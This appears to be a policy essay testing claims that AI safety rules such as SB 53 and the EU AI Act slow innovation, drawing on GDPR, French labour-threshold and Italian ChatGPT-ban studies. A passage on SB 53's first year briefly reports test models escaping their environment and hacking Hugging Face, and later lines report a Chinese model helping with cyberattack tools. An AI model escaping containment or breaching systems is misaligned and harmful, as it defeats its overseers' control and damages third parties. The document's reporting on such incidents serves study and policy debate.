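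The estimate for France as a whole comes from a model of the economy, in which the rules act like a tax of about 2.5% on profits and reduce innovation by between 5% and 6%. Nearly all the loss is in small improvements to existing products rather than in breakthroughs, presumably because an invention that could take a company from 48 employees to 500 is worth having even if the company must then set up a works council.

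This is strong evidence because the companies on either side of the threshold are so alike, and because it concerns innovation directly. The national figure depends on the model, so it is less certain than the drop at the threshold. Patents also miss much innovation, especially in software.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced an order against ChatGPT, partly over its use of personal data, and OpenAI blocked Italian users. OpenAI restored access on 28 April after making changes. The block was a natural experiment, meaning an event that affects some people but not similar people elsewhere.

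David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied Italy's ChatGPT ban in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), comparing more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, fell by about half in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered. Meanwhile, Italians' use of tools for getting around internet blocks rose. Users therefore took about two days to get around the ban or find another way to work.

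Opponents of regulation sometimes quote the 50% figure without mentioning that it applies to only two days. Half of two days' output is one day's work, or about 5% of a month with 20 working days.

Even that may be too high. Kreitmeir and Raschky's later version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), covered more than 36,000 programmers. Without ChatGPT, experienced programmers got less done on routine tasks, but less experienced ones briefly produced more and better code. The earlier result seems to have depended a lot on which programmers were counted.

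Jeremy Bertomeu and colleagues found that during Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT, the shares of Italian companies more exposed to generative AI returned about 9% less than those of less exposed companies. Share prices reflect what investors expect, so some of that gap may be due to fear of a long ban or of more bans to come. The ban lasted four weeks, so it can't show what a permanent one would do, and programmers depended on AI far less in 2023 than they do now.

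### A transfer test

These studies all examine other laws. To judge whether a result applies to an AI rule, a reader can check whether the two laws cover the same kind of company, impose the same kind of duty and restrict the same input. If all three match, the size of the measured effect is a reasonable first guess for the AI rule. If only one matches, the study may identify a way the AI rule could do harm, but its percentage shouldn't be used to estimate how much. If none match, the study supports only the widely accepted claim that regulation can do harm.

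| | Companies covered | Duty | Input restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Over 20 million, with no minimum size | Justify each use of personal data, delete it on request, report breaches | Personal data |
| French labor rules | Every company with 50 or more employees | Works council, profit-sharing and other duties to staff | Labor |
| Italian order | One supplier, and through it all its Italian users | Stop offering the product | Access to an AI model |
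| California SB 53 | A handful of developers; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework and model reports, report incidents | None |

(The 20 million comes from Jiménez Hernández, in slides on the data storage study.)

SB 53 and the GDPR differ in which companies they mainly affect. The GDPR harmed new ventures most, but SB 53 exempts them from most of its duties. Google and Meta must obey both laws, but these studies don't report separate results for companies of that size.

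The GDPR and SB 53 both require companies to keep records, assess risks and report incidents to an authority. But the GDPR also made companies change their products, for instance by asking users for permission that many refused, while SB 53 mainly requires disclosure.

Studies of rules that limit a company's inputs don't match the case of SB 53. A frontier developer's main costs are computing power and skilled staff, and the law doesn't limit how much of either the developer can use, though complying takes some staff time.

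The French rules and SB 53 both have a threshold. A developer might train a model with slightly less than 10²⁶ operations, as a French company might stop at 49 employees. But the French effect exists because thousands of small companies are close to the threshold, and crossing it costs them a noticeable share of their profit. On the invented figures used earlier, SB 53's paperwork costs a developer with $500 million in revenue perhaps a thousandth of that revenue. The finding about breakthroughs also suggests that companies making very large bets are the least likely to be put off.

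The Italian order is similar to SB 53 only if SB 53 leads a developer to withhold a model. Studying the order can show how losing a model might harm its users, but not how likely SB 53 is to make a developer withhold one.

Among other AI rules, Colorado's original law is a much closer match to the GDPR, since it covered ordinary employers, lenders and insurers and made them change how they used software. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models fall somewhere in between. They include a copyright policy, which could limit the data a developer trains on, but the heaviest duties apply to few companies.

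### The case for applying these results anyway

Someone who thinks the GDPR evidence does apply to frontier rules can make a decent argument from three things the studies have in common.

Fixed costs take a larger share of revenue at smaller companies, as they did for the two imaginary developers under SB 53. Jiménez Hernández cites industry estimates that complying with the GDPR costs a small or medium-sized company about €1.7 million and a large organization over €70 million. For a company with €20 million in revenue, €1.7 million is 8.5%, while €70 million is 0.35% for one with €20 billion. VoxEU's *How data privacy regulation shaped firm performance globally* notes that Facebook reportedly hired about 1,000 people in response to the law, which no start-up could do.

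Legal uncertainty can deter investors whatever the duties cost. Jia, Jin and colleagues argue that investors in 2018 couldn't tell which products complied, because courts had yet to interpret the law. Meyers says the AI Act has the same problem. The European Commission can change which models face the heavier duties, so a developer may spend heavily on a model under one set of rules and release it under another. New York's law also creates some of this uncertainty, because it lets a state office write further rules.

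Frontier rules can also affect companies they don't cover. Under the GDPR, small companies depended on how the big platforms chose to comply, and many platforms announced their plans only around the day enforcement began. A frontier developer's response to a rule, such as new limits on what customers may do with its model, could hurt start-ups in the same way.

This last argument seems the strongest to me, and researchers can check it. The cost of paperwork would hardly matter to start-ups, even if developers passed it on. On the earlier invented figures, SB 53 costs a large developer 0.005% of its revenue. If the developer passed on the whole cost, a start-up that spends $2 million a year on access to its model would pay $100 more. Restrictions and delays could matter far more, so researchers should compare developers' terms of use before and after a law takes effect.

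### The case against

The GDPR did most of its harm to young companies that needed outside money, depended on personal data and had investors on another continent. Frontier developers, by contrast, raise tens of billions of dollars, and much of the money behind the Californian ones comes from American investors, who can easily find out what a Californian law requires.

The GDPR also created more uncertainty than SB 53. It has 99 articles, covers almost every organization in Europe and is enforced by dozens of national and regional regulators. SB 53 is short, and although a developer may still be unsure what counts as an adequate framework, it doesn't have to redesign its product to resolve that uncertainty.

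Finally, few start-ups before 2018 had a system for deleting a user's data on request, so nearly all the cost of building one was new. By contrast, large AI developers already do much of the work SB 53 requires.

I wouldn't use any percentage from these studies to predict the effect of SB 53. The GDPR evidence is a good reason to watch for effects on start-ups that build on frontier models, and a better reason to worry about AI laws with no size threshold. Frontier rules could still do harm, but testing that requires evidence from the rules themselves.

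### Bradford on why Europe lags

Europe regulates more than the United States and has fewer large technology companies, and people often cite this alone as evidence that regulation is the reason. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, argues in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024) that other differences explain more of the gap. Europe's capital markets are shallow and divided by country, its bankruptcy laws punish founders who fail, its labor rules make risky projects expensive to wind up, and its immigration policies attract fewer skilled workers.

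Venture capital figures support her first point. Jia, Jin and colleagues report that venture investment over the past decade averaged 0.2% of GDP in the EU and 0.7% in the United States. Since 2013, the United States has had 137 venture funds larger than $1 billion and the EU has had 11. The timing also supports her argument, because Google, Amazon and Facebook were already giants long before the GDPR existed. Meyers, who has many criticisms of the AI Act, agrees with her that other factors seem to matter much more to Europe's weak growth than its regulatory standards.

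Capital markets could explain most of the gap Bradford describes even if the GDPR cut venture deals by a quarter for a while. That gap built up over decades, whereas the GDPR studies measure a change after 2018. Difference-in-differences removes the effect of Europe's lasting disadvantages from that measurement, because they were there both before and after the law.

The same law may also do more harm in a country with few local investors than in one with many. European start-ups need American money because there is too little at home, and American investors pulled back most.

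Bankruptcy, labor and immigration rules are also regulation, and the French threshold study examines the sort of labor rule Bradford has in mind. Her argument is that digital laws are probably a smaller part of the problem than several older laws unrelated to technology. Even if she is right, regulation in general may still be holding Europe back.

Nobody has measured how much of Europe's gap each cause accounts for, so "explains more" is a judgment, though a reasonable one, based on many kinds of evidence. But a legislator deciding on an AI law needs to know what that law would add, and can't learn that from the size of Europe's other problems.

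### The claim that regulation spurs innovation

Some supporters of AI rules go further and claim that regulation increases innovation. That claim has to pass the same checks as its opposite.

The best-known source of the idea that regulation can spur innovation is the Porter hypothesis, named after the economist Michael Porter. In 1995 he and Claas van der Linde argued that well-designed environmental rules push companies to find better ways of working, and that the savings can cover part of the cost of complying or even exceed it. The weaker form of the hypothesis is that a rule leads companies to invent things that help them comply, and the stronger form is that they end up better off overall.

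The weaker form has support. In a 2017 review cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato concluded that environmental rules can lead to more innovation in clean technologies and generally have small effects on competitiveness. Small effects help the case for regulation, but they aren't the gains that the stronger form predicts.

The GDPR produced a similar measured result. IAPP's *Academic report*, a news item from an association of privacy professionals, says that investment in European privacy and security start-ups rose by 50% after the law, while European start-up investment as a whole fell by 36%. Suppose investors had put €20 million into privacy start-ups and €980 million into all the others. A 50% rise would add €10 million to the first group, but if total investment fell by 36%, to €640 million, the others would lose €370 million.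 A rule can create a new market and still leave investment lower overall, so anyone who cites growth in AI auditing as a benefit of frontier rules should also report what happened to the rest of the industry.

Abiri claims more broadly that environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD". Both companies benefited from emissions rules, but also from subsidies and much cheaper batteries. Without an estimate of how they would have done under weaker standards, the claim is no better supported than one that blames SB 1047 for a company leaving California.

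*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) uses aviation as an example. In 1959, an American or Canadian passenger had a 1 in 25,000 chance of a fatal crash on each departure, and the odds in the United States and the EU are now about 1 in 29 million. Stricter rules surely helped, but so did better engines and navigation, and the figures measure safety rather than innovation. The paper also uses "innovation" to mean responsible innovation. If irresponsible products don't count as innovation, a rule that stops them can't reduce it, and the claim that regulation stifles innovation becomes untestable.

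### What a game-theoretic model can show

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) offers a more careful argument that regulation can help the companies it binds. Its mathematical model has two companies. A developer builds a general-purpose AI model and brings it to some level of safety, then a second company adapts it for a particular use and can make it safer. The two share the revenue.

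In the simplest version, revenue is proportional to the final product's safety, and each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds. Suppose each unit of safety brings in 4 units of money, the two companies split this equally, and adding *x* units costs a company *x*². Each company earns 2 for every unit it adds, so it stops at 1 unit, beyond which adding more would cost more than it earns. The product's safety is 2, and each company makes a profit of 2 × 2 − 1 = 3.

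Now suppose a regulator requires the second company to reach a safety level of 1.8. The developer can then stop spending on safety altogether, because the second company must reach 1.8 regardless of what the developer spends. The product ends up less safe than it was without the rule. If the regulator instead sets high enough minimums for both companies, they both do better.

| Rule | Final safety | Developer's profit | Second company's profit |
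|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Second company must reach 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| Developer must reach 2, second company must reach 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The last row works because each company benefits when the other spends more on safety, but neither would spend more on its own, and the rule commits them both to doing so. In a fuller version of the model, Laufer and colleagues show that a product's performance can improve as well.

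This result is a reason to doubt that regulating only the uses of AI is always the cautious choice. But the gains depend on the assumption that customers pay more for safer products. If they paid nothing extra, the minimums in the last row would only add costs. The model shows that regulation could benefit developers under certain conditions, but it contains no data on whether those conditions hold. Anyone using it as evidence about SB 53 would first have to measure how much more customers pay for safer AI models.

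## Measuring innovation after frontier rules took effect

The evidence from the rules is recent. By early December 2026, the EU's duties for general-purpose models had applied for sixteen months and SB 53 had applied for eleven. The European Commission's power to fine model developers was four months old.

Governor Newsom wrote in California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (September 2026) that SB 53 and the state's other technology laws prove "innovation and economic growth are fully compatible with appropriate guardrails". The order mentions that 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are in California, but that matches the Forbes count from April 2024, before anyone had introduced SB 53.

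### Choosing the measures first

A researcher should choose the measures before looking at the results, because there are so many statistics about AI that someone on either side can find one that supports their view. The measures below cover releases, capability, spending, new entrants and how long European users wait for access.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public releases of Opus-class or larger models | 3 in 2025 | At least 6 in 2026 |
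| Speed at which OpenAI's pretraining loss fell | 1 (2022–2025) | 4 to 10 (2026) |
| Alphabet's capital spending | About $91 billion in 2025 | $175–185 billion planned for 2026 |
| Meta's capital spending | About $72 billion in 2025 | $115–135 billion planned for 2026 |
| Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations | No reliable count | 2 by May 2026 |
| Wait between US and EU launch of OpenAI's main model | None for GPT-4o (May 2024) | None for GPT-5 (August 2025) |

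The 2026 release count includes Opus 4.6, 4.8, 5 and 5.5, and Fable 5 and 5.2. Commenters mention all six in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong. The count leaves out Mythos, which Anthropic released only to selected users. Anthropic decides what counts as a new version, so a doubled count doesn't show that innovation doubled.

Release counts also can't detect a constant delay. Suppose a developer finishes a model on the first day of every second month, and a law makes it wait three weeks each time. Customers still get a new model every two months, so the count hardly changes, although every model is three weeks late. Measuring the delay requires knowing when each model was ready. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026), reporting on Anthropic's latest disclosures in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, describes internal models from August, September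 and November 2026 that the company had not released by early December. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model. The gap between internal and public models would be useful to track, but a wider gap could have many causes. Anthropic has also postponed a training run to January 2027, which its chief executive lists among the company's voluntary actions.

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), the research organization METR estimates that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did between 2022 and 2025. Improvement in the models' measured capabilities sped up much less.

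Loss and capability scores can show different amounts of progress because developers also improve models after pretraining, mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its successes. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower (better) loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. A researcher who used only loss would have missed much of the progress of 2024 and 2025.

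The choice of starting date also affects the result. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the research group Epoch AI found that the best score on its capability index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before. It dated the acceleration to April 2024, sixteen months before the EU's duties applied. A comparison of 2026 with the average of the previous four years may therefore show an acceleration that began before either law.

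The spending figures come from what Alphabet and Meta told investors early in 2026. They cover all capital spending, including computers that serve existing customers. They are also only plans, though a company planning to spend $180 billion has usually signed many of the contracts.

The evidence on new entrants is the weakest. California keeps no public register of frontier developers, and the table's count of two comes from CSIS. New York's registration requirement, which starts in January 2027, should produce a better list.

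### Products that came late to Europe

Opponents of the AI Act often mention products that reached Europe late or never arrived. The companies' own explanations mostly involve other laws.

| Product | First launch | EU launch | Law involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Data protection; the Irish regulator wanted an assessment first |
| Anthropic's Claude website | July 2023 | May 2024 | Anthropic named none when it launched |
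| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025, text only | Data protection; the Irish regulator objected to training on users' posts |
| Meta's Llama models that handle images | September 2024 | License excluded EU companies and residents | Meta blamed "unpredictable" regulation, and the dispute was about the GDPR |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law |
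| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | OpenAI named no particular law |
| Apple's Live Translation for AirPods | September 2025 | December 2025 | Digital Markets Act |

Of the products in the table, only Live Translation came out after the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply, and Apple blamed its delay in Europe on a different law. The table therefore contains no case of those duties keeping a product out of Europe. But it is good evidence that European technology law as a whole delays products, sometimes by more than a year.

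A company's explanation for withholding a feature isn't proof of the cause. Apple opposes the Digital Markets Act and benefits if European customers blame the law for missing features. A company could also have the AI Act in mind without mentioning it, especially in 2024, when lawyers were still working out what the new law required.

Comparing Britain with the EU partly tests whether the AI Act delays product launches, because Britain kept the GDPR's main rules after leaving the EU but never adopted the AI Act. OpenAI withheld Sora from Britain as well as the EU, so the AI Act alone can't explain that delay. Anthropic opened its Claude website to British users ten months before EU users, which makes an EU-specific reason more likely in that case. But the AI Act was still a draft for most of that time, and Anthropic may have lacked the staff to launch everywhere at once.

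The AI Act also unintentionally tested how much developers feared its duties. A model already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 has until August 2027 to comply, while a newer one must comply immediately. A developer that expected heavy costs therefore had a reason to release its next model before that date. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August and OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, each in Europe on the same day as in the United States. Releasing GPT-5 a week earlier could have given OpenAI two more years to comply.

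OpenAI apparently didn't think those two years were worth a rushed launch. But the model may not have been ready, and the Commission couldn't impose fines until the following August. Opus 4.1 is weaker evidence, because Anthropic could argue it was only an update to a model already on sale.

Delays in 2026 need extra care because US export controls also restricted access to some models. CSIS reports that on 12 June the federal government issued an export control directive that blocked people who weren't US citizens from using Mythos and Fable. A researcher who recorded only that Europeans lacked access to Fable that month could easily blame EU rules for the effect of the US directive.

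### Who signed the EU Code of Practice

About two dozen companies had signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice by the start of August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act.

xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It objected to the rest as harmful to innovation and called the copyright provisions overreach. Google signed the whole Code but warned that it could slow AI development in Europe, particularly if it departed from existing copyright law or exposed trade secrets.

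xAI accepted the chapter that most resembles SB 53 and rejected the chapters on copyright and transparency, so the disagreement had little to do with the safety paperwork that opponents of frontier rules usually criticize. But signatures are only weak evidence that the Code is easy to comply with. The AI Act binds developers whether or not they sign, and those that refuse have to show in some other way that they comply, so a developer might sign a burdensome Code because the alternative looks worse.

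Meta chose not to sign, so comparing it with the signatories is not a natural experiment. If Meta releases fewer models in Europe than Google does, the cause could be whatever made it refuse, such as its dispute over training on users' posts.

### SB 53's first year

Counting published safety frameworks would greatly exaggerate what SB 53 changed. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks in 2023, Google DeepMind in May 2024 and Meta in February 2025, all before Newsom signed the law. Anthropic published a separate framework for complying with SB 53 in December 2025, but much of it described existing practice. A count would also miss that SB 53 made it illegal for large developers to ignore their own frameworks. AEI considers holding developers to their safety commitments a benefit of mandated transparency.

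Nobody outside government knows how many incidents developers have reported, because developers report confidentially to California's Office of Emergency Services, whose first public summary isn't due until 2027. Zero reports could mean that nothing serious happened, that developers failed to report incidents, or that the law's definition excluded what did happen.

The definition excluded some serious events. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* that two models OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment in July, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. SB 53 did not require the companies to report any of these events, and OpenAI made its own incident public.

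Europe has a similar gap. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* states that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of software packages. OpenAI also hasn't said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The institute partly blames legal uncertainty about which incidents count. If developers report little, they also spend little on reporting, so their costs in 2026 may be lower than they would be if the law worked as lawmakers intended.

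Enforcement has been equally thin. The February allegation against OpenAI led to no known penalty, and it is unclear whether California's November lawsuit relies on SB 53.

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. Constantin reports that it was the first major developer to ask for changes. OpenAI wanted the law to cover models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for conduct that could breach another company's security and expose its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development.

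OpenAI would be unlikely to ask for more of SB 53 if it found the law crippling, so its request is some evidence that it can bear the law's costs. But there are other explanations: OpenAI had just hacked another company and needed to repair its reputation, and its proposed definition is narrow. It may also want a standard that smaller competitors find harder to meet.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a blueprint, published by OpenAI in June, that would write the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then override state laws. A developer that expects a national law based on SB 53 has a reason to improve SB 53, even if it would rather have no such law.

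California may soon go further than OpenAI asked. In November the governor's office released recommendations, which it summarized in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They include:

- baseline standards set by the state for all AI companies
- independent testing during training, development and deployment
- power for the state to order an emergency shutdown
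- power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors

These proposals would change what researchers can test. A new shutdown duty could provide evidence on the 2024 forecasts about SB 1047's shutdown duty. Standards for "all AI companies" would also cover start-ups that SB 53 exempts, and would make the findings on the GDPR more relevant.

They also make the effects of SB 53 harder to isolate. If investment falls in early 2027, investors may be reacting to SB 53, the law California might pass, or the New York and Illinois laws that take effect in January.

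### The models below 10²⁶ operations

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10²⁶ operations. Some of those models had advanced the frontier. According to backslashN, Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training. SB 53 also counts later training, so the figure can fairly be compared with the law's threshold.

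Most Claude releases of 2026 were therefore not frontier models under SB 53, however capable they were. Anthropic itself would still have had duties if even one of its other models was trained above the threshold.

| Anthropic's largest training run | Is Anthropic covered? | Which models need a report at release? |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁶ operations, and the model is public | Yes | Only models above the threshold |
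| Above 10²⁶ operations, but the model is unreleased | Yes | None yet |
| Never above 10²⁶, and no such run under way | No | None |

The first row seems most likely. Kaplan wrote "most", and Vladimir Nesov points out in the LessWrong thread that this leaves room for Mythos and Fable to exceed the threshold. Anthropic would then have to publish a framework, protect whistleblowers and send the state summaries of internal risks. But it would have to publish a report at release for only a minority of its models, and anything it published about the others would be voluntary.

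The incident rules have the same problem because they concern frontier models. If a Claude model trained with 8×10²⁵ operations broke into a hospital's computers, SB 53 might not require its developer to report it, though the developer would have to report the same act by a larger model if it met the definition of a critical incident.

A model trained with 5×10²⁵ operations needs no report in California but is subject to the EU's heavier duties, which start at 10²⁵. Kaplan wrote that many Claude models used considerably less than 10²⁶ operations, but he gave no figures, so his disclosure doesn't show how many fall between the two thresholds.

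That remark does bear on the worry that developers would train just below the threshold to avoid the law. A developer whose only aim was avoidance would stop at around 9×10²⁵ operations, because it could use that much compute without taking on the law's duties. Using much less suggests that Anthropic found more efficient ways to train good models. Publishing the amount of compute used for each model would settle the question.

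Outsiders' estimates of training compute can't settle which models exceed the threshold. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with about 3×10²⁶ operations. He now thinks several of them used less than 10²⁶, which would make his earlier guess at least three times too high for those models. The CSIS count of models above the threshold also relies on outside estimates, which could contain errors of that size.

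As training becomes more efficient, capable models will keep falling below the law's computing threshold. Nesov guesses that recent methods cut the computing power needed to about a third. If Fable 5 took 3×10²⁶ operations, a developer using those methods could train an equally capable model with about 10²⁶, and a further small improvement would bring it below the threshold.

California's legislature made that hard to fix quickly. Before passing SB 53, it excluded models below the computing threshold and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the bill covered, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Instead, the Department of Technology recommends new definitions every year, and only the legislature can adopt them. The department's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of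 the Business and Professions Code*.

Free-market groups also support updating the definition as AI advances. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues that the law's value depends partly on whether California updates it. The Center for Data Innovation, which produced the €31 billion estimate, argues in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) that too broad a definition would burden fairly harmless models. That is a real risk if California simply lowers the threshold, because a threshold of 10²⁵ could cover many models that are no longer near the frontier.

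SB 53 applies only to models above a threshold, so averaging across all models understates its effect on the ones it covers. Suppose a developer releases ten models in a year, three of them above the threshold, and the law delays each of those three by four weeks. The average delay across all ten is 1.2 weeks. A researcher who assumed that the law covered every model would estimate less than a third of the actual delay per covered model.

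### Why rapid progress doesn't prove the rules harmless

METR estimates that OpenAI's pretraining loss has been falling at least four times as fast since the start of 2026, when SB 53 took effect. The timing is poor evidence that the law made OpenAI's research more productive, and equally poor evidence that it did no harm.

Estimating what OpenAI would have achieved without the rules is hard because they apply to every leading developer. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all offer models in both California and the EU. Chinese developers are a poor comparison group because they also sell abroad, and American export controls limit the chips they can buy. Smaller developers face fewer duties, but they also have less money and different customers.

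Comparing models above and below SB 53's threshold would work better, since one company may release both. If its larger models started taking longer to reach customers in 2026 and its smaller ones didn't, SB 53 would be a plausible cause. But larger models may need more safety testing for reasons unrelated to the law, and a company that writes the same report for every model would show no difference even if the law delayed its releases.

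Another reason to expect little visible change is that the laws overlap with what developers already do. CSIS found that the state bills that became law were modest and mirrored existing industry practice, while the stricter bills failed. Both sides should therefore have expected no visible harm from SB 53, and the lack of it is weak evidence about the effects of a law that would make developers do something new.

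The AI boom could also hide a large loss caused by regulation. Epoch AI's index grew about 1.9 times as fast after April 2024 as before. If a law had cut that later growth rate by a fifth, the index would still have grown about 52% faster than before April 2024, and a chart would still show a steep rise. But users would have lost a fifth of each year's improvement.

Supporters of regulation have to meet the same standard when they credit these laws with making models safer. The July escapes happened while SB 53 was in force, but that doesn't prove the law useless, since more escapes might have happened without it.

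### How large an effect the data could rule out

Anthropic's three releases in 2025 and six in 2026 are too few to rule out anything but a collapse in its release rate. If releases come at random around some average rate, these counts are compatible with anything from a fall of about half in the underlying rate to a more than tenfold rise, so a 20% reduction would not be detectable.

The estimates of pretraining loss aren't much more informative about the effect of regulation. METR's range is four to ten times the 2022–2025 speed. If OpenAI actually reached four times that speed, the rules and everything else that held it back could have reduced its speed by 60%, if it would have reached ten times without any regulation, or not at all, if it would have reached four anyway. The data do rule out a fall below the 2022–2025 speed, but hardly anyone predicted that a disclosure law would cause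 one.

Capital spending is a more precise measure but still far too coarse to detect the cost of SB 53's paperwork. Alphabet's plan for 2026 was a range $10 billion wide, so a law that cut its spending by 5%, or about $9 billion, could go unnoticed. On the invented figures used earlier, the paperwork costs a large developer $1 million a year, which is 9,000 times smaller than that cut.

Delays would be easier to detect if developers published the date they finished training each model. Suppose the time from then to release typically varies by about four weeks either way. With six models before a law and six after, a researcher could reliably detect an average delay of about five weeks. Detecting a two-week delay would take 32 models before the law and 32 after. Any one developer is unlikely to release that many soon, so researchers would have to combine data from several companies.

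Economists have apparently not yet published an estimate of how SB 53 or the EU's duties for general-purpose models affected investment or start-ups. The closest work is the appliedAI Institute for Europe's comparison of German start-ups, which concerns high-risk uses. A study of the frontier rules could compare start-ups that depend on a covered developer's models with start-ups that use other models, before and after the developer changed its terms. It would need customer data that only the developers have.

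In September 2025, Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association said that SB 53 "risks stifling frontier model development", according to Route Fifty's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025). The forecast is untestable as worded. If "stifling" meant that developers would release fewer or weaker models in 2026 than in 2025, the forecast is not borne out. If it meant that they would release somewhat fewer models, or release them a few weeks later, than they would have without the law, we can't tell whether the forecast was right because of the limits above.

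## Testing the claim that safety rules weaken security

The claim that safety rules weaken national security builds on the claim that they slow innovation, since a rule that slows nobody can't cost a country its lead. Someone who says that a law like SB 53 helps China is relying on four premises:

1. The law slows American developers by a meaningful amount.
2. It doesn't slow Chinese developers equally, and neither does anything China requires of them.
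3. The capability gap, meaning how far China's best models trail America's, therefore shrinks.
4. A smaller gap makes the United States less secure.

The argument holds only if all four are true. If each had a 70% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all four are true would be 24%.

### What companies told the government

Companies usually state one or two of the premises and leave out the rest. The first statement below comes from OpenAI's letter against SB 1047. Law professor Abiri quotes the others in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, which attacks the whole argument.

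| Speaker and occasion | Statement | Premise |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, letter on SB 1047, August 2024 | Federal rules would "position the U.S. to lead the development of global standards" | State rules slow developers (implied) |
| OpenAI, submission on the AI Action Plan, March 2025 | State laws could impose "burdensome compliance requirements" and undermine national security | Rules slow developers; a smaller lead is dangerous |
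| Google, submission on the AI Action Plan, March 2025 | In the global AI competition, "policy decisions will determine the outcome" | Rules change the gap |
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Senate testimony, July 2023 | A US pause would hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values" | China would not slow down; a smaller lead is dangerous |
| Sam Altman of OpenAI, Senate testimony, May 2025 | Asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down" | Some rules don't slow developers |

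None of these statements includes a figure for the slowdown, the gap or the effect on security. Google's can't be tested, because the company could attribute any outcome to some policy decision. Amodei was arguing against a pause in AI development, which would slow developers far more than a disclosure law, and Anthropic later endorsed SB 53. Anthropic's submission on the Action Plan warned that American developers might have to move overseas, but it gave a shortage of energy as the reason.

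### How large a slowdown would matter

Nobody has measured how much SB 53 slows a developer. Its paperwork probably costs a large developer a tiny share of revenue, so a meaningful slowdown would have to come from later releases or slower research, which would change the gap in different ways.

Suppose the United States leads China by seven months. If a law delays every American release by three weeks, the lead among released models shrinks by three weeks in total, not three weeks per release. If the law instead makes American research 5% slower, the lead shrinks by 0.6 months a year, or three months in five years. To eliminate the lead in two years, a law would have to slow American research by 29% while Chinese research continued at full speed.

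A late release also matters less for security than for customers. SB 53's report isn't due until release, so a developer can use a new model in its own research, or let a government agency evaluate it, before the report is ready. Someone who thinks SB 53 threatens America's lead should therefore explain how it slows research.

### China's own rules

In January 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote that President Biden had "hamstrung American AI companies" with his executive order on AI without asking whether China would do the same. Sacks said it obviously would not.

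China already had binding rules, the Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023. According to Abiri, they require companies to file their algorithms with the government, carry out security assessments and keep their models' output in line with "core socialist values". The main regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, can in practice keep a chatbot from the public until it is satisfied.

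| | China's Interim Measures | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | Generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations |
| Main concern | Political and social content | Catastrophic risks |
| Before launch | Filing and security assessment | Publish a report, no approval needed |
| Companies affected | Hundreds | A handful |

The Chinese process was slow at first. Baidu waited about six months for the assessment of its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, in 2023. But regulators approved more than 40 models in the six months to January 2024, and 346 services had registered by March 2025. The government had also softened the rules before they took effect by dropping a plan to license every service in advance. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, whom Abiri quotes, thinks this lenient approach may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage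 over American and European ones.

China's AI rules do little to address the dangers that frontier safety rules are meant to prevent. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that another Chinese model answered sensitive biology questions much more often than American models did, and that it never refused to help in ten tests of developing cyberattack tools. These findings fit a system that mainly polices political speech within China.

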